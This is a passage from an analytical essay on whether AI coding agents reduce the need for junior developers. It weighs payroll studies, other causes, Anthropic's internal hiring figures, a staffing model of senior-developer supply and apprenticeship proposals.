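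Monperrus objects only to compulsory review of agents' work, which the 88.1% figure does not measure. He expects people to go on specifying work and directing agents. The threshold behind the figure is also low, so an engineer who sent three short corrections counts the same as one who rewrote a module. A pull request that needed only two instructions counts as autonomous even if somebody read every line before the merge.

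## Whether agents reduce the need for junior developers

Most people who can supervise a coding agent well spent years as junior developers, fixing small bugs and revising code that reviewers sent back. Agents now do much of that work. If employers stop hiring beginners as a result, the engineers who approve risky changes and design the automatic checks will eventually retire with nobody to replace them.

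People often conflate three claims: that employers now hire fewer juniors, that agents are the reason, and that the industry will need fewer juniors over time. Payroll records are good evidence about hiring but weaker evidence about the cause, since interest rates and much else changed in the same years. They can't show how many juniors the industry will need, because any shortage of senior developers caused by hiring fewer beginners today would appear only several years from now.

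### Employment of young developers

The most widely quoted figure is that US employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022. It comes from Stanford research on payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. *A proposal* (2026), a November blog post about hiring junior engineers, still uses the figure, but according to a newsletter by Sivan, it covers October 2022 to July 2025. The decline seems to have lasted. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* showed large declines among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers.

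Age is only a rough guide to experience. A 40-year-old in their first programming job is a junior developer but falls into the older group in these figures.

In the latest full study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect, then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed two-fifths, which include software development, with workers of the same age in the rest.

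From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Relative to where each group started, employment in the exposed occupations ended 19% lower than in the others. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The 19% covers many occupations, including customer service, so it is a different measure from the 20% for developers.

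Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. In the exposed occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Young workers fell behind because firms hired fewer of them, while those who already had jobs became less likely to leave. A team can therefore stop hiring juniors without laying anyone off.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Coding agents can't have caused most of the 20% fall in employment among young developers, because the fall was nearly over before many people used agents. Only 31% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used them at work. ADP Research found that in January 2024, when AI coding tools mostly suggested the next few lines of code, the United States already employed fewer developers than it had six years earlier. Those older tools may have reduced hiring too, but the Stanford lab attributes the declines before 2024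 mostly to causes other than AI.

One possible explanation is interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022. Higher rates make it more expensive to fund investments that bring a return years later, such as training beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and several other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares young workers' employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records since 2018.

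| What the researchers adjusted for | Change in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points, barely more than chance |
| All three | −8.0 points, which could be chance |

Interest rates make almost no difference, but the measure of sensitivity to them comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how rates affected software firms. Still, the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, which is harder to explain by borrowing costs.

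Adjusting for education changes the estimate the most. The pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared, and because jobs exposed to AI mostly go to graduates, employers would then hire fewer of them for those jobs with or without AI. But AI may also be especially good at the written, formal knowledge that people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as the ends of a range.

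Firms also hired heavily in exposed occupations during the pandemic, so some of the later fall could be a return to normal. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. A return to the 2018–2019 level accounts for about 13 of those points, leaving about 17 that pandemic over-hiring doesn't explain.

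To check whether the slump in technology hiring drove the result, Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations from the data and found much the same gap. They also count this as evidence against the effect of a 2022 US tax change that stopped firms from deducting the full cost of software development immediately. The test shows that young workers in other jobs exposed to AI fell behind too, but it can't show why young developers did, because it excludes them. Both the tax change and earlier over-hiring could have reduced the number of jobs for junior developers even if they had little effect on other occupations.

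Researchers disagree on how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Lambert and Schindler (2026), who found that the link weakened greatly when they controlled for remote work. When Brynjolfsson's team followed that method as closely as possible on ADP data, exposure still predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires. The results could differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, or because they defined "junior" by role instead of age.

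The pattern is also much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed in the ADP records, but only 2.2 points behind in the American Community Survey, and the 2.2-point gap could be due to chance. The researchers' summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), attributes the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. Software developers don't typically work in those sectors, so the national data may cast less doubt on the figures for developers than on the headline figure of 19%.

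The best evidence for an effect of AI comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations where people mostly delegate whole tasks to the AI model Claude with those where they mostly collaborate with it. Young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in delegation, and the decline was steadily smaller for older workers. Collaboration had no clear association with young workers' employment and was associated with slightly higher employment among people over 40. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. Still, the researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

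### Firms that adopt AI, and studies that find little

A more direct test is to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one such study, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), which found that fewer people entered entry-level roles. They warn that this approach has its own problems. A firm that buys coding agents may also be cutting costs in other ways, and a firm that hasn't bought them may already be holding back on hiring because it expects to buy them. The total effect is also hard to work out, because when a developer turned away by one firm gets a job at another, the difference between the two firms grows by more than the number of jobs lost.

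Other researchers find little effect so far. TechInformed describes a March 2026 paper by two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who used a national survey to compare workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with workers in occupations with no exposure. Unemployment had followed similar trends in both groups since late 2022. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, but the drop was barely statistically significant. Some of the young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in an existing job, taken a different one or gone back to college.

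Workers in jobs highly exposed to AI may not use it much. According to Anthropic, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but TechInformed reports that Claude covered only 33% of them in practice. The results of studies that rank jobs by what AI could do may therefore partly reflect some other feature of office work, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they ranked jobs by actual use.

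In July 2026, McCrory wrote that there was still no significant effect on the US labour market, with unemployment at 4.2% (Fortune, 2026). This doesn't conflict with a sharp fall in junior hiring. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford lab's sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed workers is less than half a percent of all jobs. That would hardly change the national unemployment rate, which counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work.

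### Anthropic's own hiring

Anthropic is the clearest case of an employer that links fewer junior hires to agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, reports that it has been filling a smaller share of technical positions with juniors. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff, according to the study's figures as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). "Junior" refers to job level, not age.

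These are shares of a company that was growing very fast. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, while technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total. Suppose it began with 1,000 people and these changes happened over the same period:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Technical staff | 610 | 1,680 |
| Junior technical staff | 128 | 235 |

The periods don't match exactly, but Anthropic probably employs more junior technical staff than it did in early 2025. The junior share of technical hires has fallen more steeply, to 9%, so the company would have to hire three times as many technical people in total to take on as many juniors as before. Technical hiring grew, but more slowly than hiring in sales, finance and recruiting.

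Several things point to agents as a cause of the decline in junior hiring. Postings for juniors fell most sharply from December 2025, and engineering and research teams had put less emphasis on junior positions by April. In a survey that month, roughly one in three machine-learning managers and one in five software managers reported that AI had led them to hire less. But most software managers did not report this, and the question wasn't specific to juniors.

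The closest thing to a comparison group is other roles within the company. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, reports that the number of juniors grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. Those teams might have needed more experienced people anyway because their work was harder. According to the study, employees don't adopt tools at random. A successful company can also attract experienced applicants more easily than it could two years earlier.

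Anthropic sells these agents, so a finding that they replace junior work also serves as advertising. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing ahead of an expected stock market listing. The hiring figures may well be accurate, and they are good evidence about Anthropic, but few other employers have agents that work six hours for every hour their staff work, as Anthropic's did by August 2026.

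### Employers who want experience and employers who want beginners

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks agents make experienced people more valuable. In an interview quoted by The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, he said the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". An experienced researcher used to need a large team to run experiments. Claude now runs them, so the researcher's judgement about which ones to run has more effect, and that team is no longer necessary.

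This is plausible for research, where choosing the wrong question can waste months, but less obvious for ordinary software. In Anthropic's study of agent sessions, success depended much more on basic competence than on mastery, which suggests that a developer with a few years of experience might supervise many tasks nearly as well as one with twenty. Long experience may matter more for maintenance, which that study didn't cover. Wilmers and colleagues also found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly prioritise autonomy and judgement, which some beginners have, over technical expertise.

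A few employers are instead recruiting more beginners. According to *A proposal*, the e-commerce software company Shopify expanded its internship programme from about 100 people a year to more than 1,000, and the internet company Cloudflare set a goal of 1,111 interns for 2026. The post argues that hiring beginners is in an employer's own interest because they cost much less than senior engineers and are available. Senior positions made up 71% of the growth in software job postings between May 2025 and May 2026, so competing for experienced people is getting more expensive.

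Internships aren't permanent jobs, and the figures don't include how many of these interns stay. A large programme also needs experienced people to supervise it, which a startup may not have. Still, the examples show that companies with access to the same agents can reach opposite decisions about hiring beginners.

### A staffing model

How many juniors a firm should hire depends on how many seniors it will need later. Suppose a firm has 100 senior developers and loses 8 of them a year. It needs 8 promotions to replace them. If 80% of its juniors become seniors after five years, then:

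juniors to hire each year = seniors who leave each year / share of juniors who become seniors = 8 / 0.8 = 10

Suppose agents take over the simple work and the firm cuts junior hiring from 10 a year to 3. For the first five years, the number of seniors stays the same because the juniors hired earlier are still reaching promotion. The firm saves money as its junior group shrinks from about 50 to 15. In the sixth year, the first smaller group comes up for promotion and provides only 2.4 new seniors. If 8 seniors keep leaving each year, the firm has a net loss of 5.6 seniors that year and every year after.

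In practice, a smaller group would probably lose fewer people. The last column shows the result if the firm always loses 8% of its remaining seniors.

| End of year | Seniors if 8 leave every year | Seniors if 8% leave every year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 94 | 94 |
| 10 | 72 | 76 |
| 15 | 44 | 60 |
| 20 | 16 | 50 |

The delay makes the mistake hard to notice and slow to correct. A manager who sees the shortage in year 10 and returns to hiring 10 juniors a year will get no extra promotions until year 15 or 16. On this timetable, juniors whom employers didn't hire in 2023 would have become seniors around 2028, so present shortages or surpluses of senior staff are weak evidence of whether employers have cut junior hiring too far.

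If agents halve the number of seniors the firm needs to 50, it has to hire 5 juniors a year to replace the 4 seniors who leave. Hiring 3 a year produces only 2.4 promotions, which is still too few in the long run. But the firm starts with 50 more seniors than it needs, so if 8% leave each year, it can hire 3 juniors a year through year 15 and still have 50 seniors at the end of year 20. It has to raise its hiring to 5 in year 16, before it has any shortage. If it stopped hiring juniors completely, it would drop below 50 seniors in year 14.

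A large cut in junior hiring could be reasonable if agents halve the need for seniors, but that isn't certain. Cheaper software may lead customers to ask for more of it, and a firm that builds twice as much might still need 100 seniors. Rules requiring a senior engineer to approve critical changes also raise the number.

The number of juniors a firm needs to hire depends as much on the share who become seniors as on the number of seniors it needs. Earlier experiments found that people often learned less when AI did the work for them. If a smaller share of juniors develop the skills for promotion, the firm has to hire more juniors to fill the same number of senior roles.

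| Seniors needed | Juniors to hire each year if 80% become seniors | Juniors to hire each year if 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 8 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 |
| 150 | 15 | 24 |

If agents halve the need for seniors but also reduce the share of juniors who succeed to 50%, the firm has to hire 8 juniors a year, almost as many as it did before agents. An agent that explains code might instead help more juniors succeed, or shorten the time to promotion from five years to three. Faster promotion wouldn't change how many juniors the firm has to hire each year, but it would let the firm correct a mistake sooner.

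### Why a firm may leave the training to others

The firm in the example can hire 3 juniors a year and recruit about 6 experienced developers from elsewhere, which is easier than hiring 10 juniors a year. This works as long as other firms keep training people.

Suppose ten such firms all try it. Each loses 8 seniors a year and promotes 2.4, so together they lose 80 and promote 24. If all 80 leave the profession, the ten firms are short 56 seniors a year and can only outbid each other for those who remain. But if 50 of the 80 move to another of the ten firms, the group loses only 30 seniors a year and is short 6.

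The long-run need for junior developers depends heavily on how many experienced developers retire or change careers each year, which hiring figures alone don't show. Multiplying one firm's staff turnover by the number of firms in the industry doesn't give a valid estimate of that number.

Even a firm that expects a shortage of senior developers may not want to train juniors. Suppose a junior costs $80,000 more over five years than their work is worth, counting pay and the time of those who teach them, and 80% of juniors become seniors. The firm then spends $100,000 for each senior it produces. If recruiting an experienced developer costs an extra $60,000 in fees and higher pay, recruiting is cheaper. If a quarter of the new seniors leave as soon as they are promoted, the cost of training rises to about $133,000 for each one who stays.

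Agents could widen this difference. Juniors used to offset part of the cost of their training by fixing small bugs and writing routine tests. If an agent does the same work for a few dollars, a junior's output is worth less to the firm. If this raises the cost of training a junior from $80,000 to $120,000, each senior costs the firm $150,000, not counting the cost of those who leave.

*A proposal* describes an outcome in which every company benefits from a supply of trained seniors but would prefer another company to pay for the training. Rising pay for seniors should eventually make training worthwhile again. In the example, that happens once recruiting costs more than training, but a junior hired then still needs five years to become a senior.

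Wilmers and colleagues list Anthropic's measures for existing employees, including share ownership, early warning of jobs at risk and moves to other roles, but acknowledge that none directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring. They also call for government policy on retraining and income support. Neither would necessarily give a beginner five years of practice on real systems. A firm could pay for that practice itself or share the cost with others.

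### A different junior job

Some people expect the junior role to change rather than disappear. If agents write the code, employers would look for beginners who can work out what to build and judge the result. Coding interviews are a poor way to find them.

Several companies have already changed their interviews. According to *A proposal*, in 2025 the design company Canva replaced its test of computer science fundamentals with one that requires candidates to use AI. Meta replaced one of its two on-site coding rounds with an AI-assisted one, and Google is trying out rounds that test AI-assisted work and understanding of existing code.

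*A proposal* would go further and have one AI model play a customer while the candidate builds something with another. In the shop example, the simulated manager might ask for discount codes, and the interviewer would see whether the candidate asks what happens on a code's last day. Every candidate would face the same situation, which matters because structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones. The post cites research that found correlations with later performance of 0.42 and 0.19, respectively.

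Such an interview could find people who notice an ambiguous request. An employer would still have to check whether these people do better work a year later, and whether they can find a fault in code that the agent keeps describing as correct. The post calls for candidates who can keep a whole system in mind, which is much harder to judge in an afternoon with a small program. Better selection also doesn't give promising beginners the practice they need to become senior developers.

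Allan, a speaker at the software conference QCon London, treats that practice as the central issue. In *The Ladder is Missing Rungs* (2026), Allan argues that relying on AI tools disrupts how junior developers build skills and so threatens the supply of engineers able to oversee autonomous systems. The payroll research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues offers some indirect support for teaching through practice. They found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice and mentoring, although they don't claim that AI caused this.

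A supervised apprenticeship would provide the practice deliberately, because the ordinary work no longer does. At the shop, an apprentice might spend the first year like this:

1. Fix small faults in the checkout without an agent, then compare the fix with an agent's.
2. Review agents' pull requests before a senior does, and find out what the senior noticed that they missed.
3. Write requests for an agent, and explain the resulting code to the senior before anyone merges it.
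4. Take responsibility for one part of the system, such as refunds, including faults that customers report months later.

An agent could produce most of the output of the first two steps more cheaply, so the firm has to treat those steps as training. The last step is the hardest to replace with a course, because some design mistakes become visible only after months of further changes.

Training apprentices mainly takes senior developers' time. Suppose a firm with 100 seniors hires 10 apprentices a year for five years, so that it has about 50 apprentices at once. If each apprentice needs three hours a week with a senior, the total is 150 hours a week, or an hour and a half per senior. Developers at Microsoft typically spent 6 to 10 hours a week on code review, so the extra time is noticeable but not enormous. Apprentices who become good at review could offset some of it by reviewing code themselves.

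Nobody yet knows whether such a programme would turn 50% or 80% of apprentices into capable supervisors. A firm could start to find out by using the planted-fault exercises described earlier and comparing each apprentice's results from year to year.
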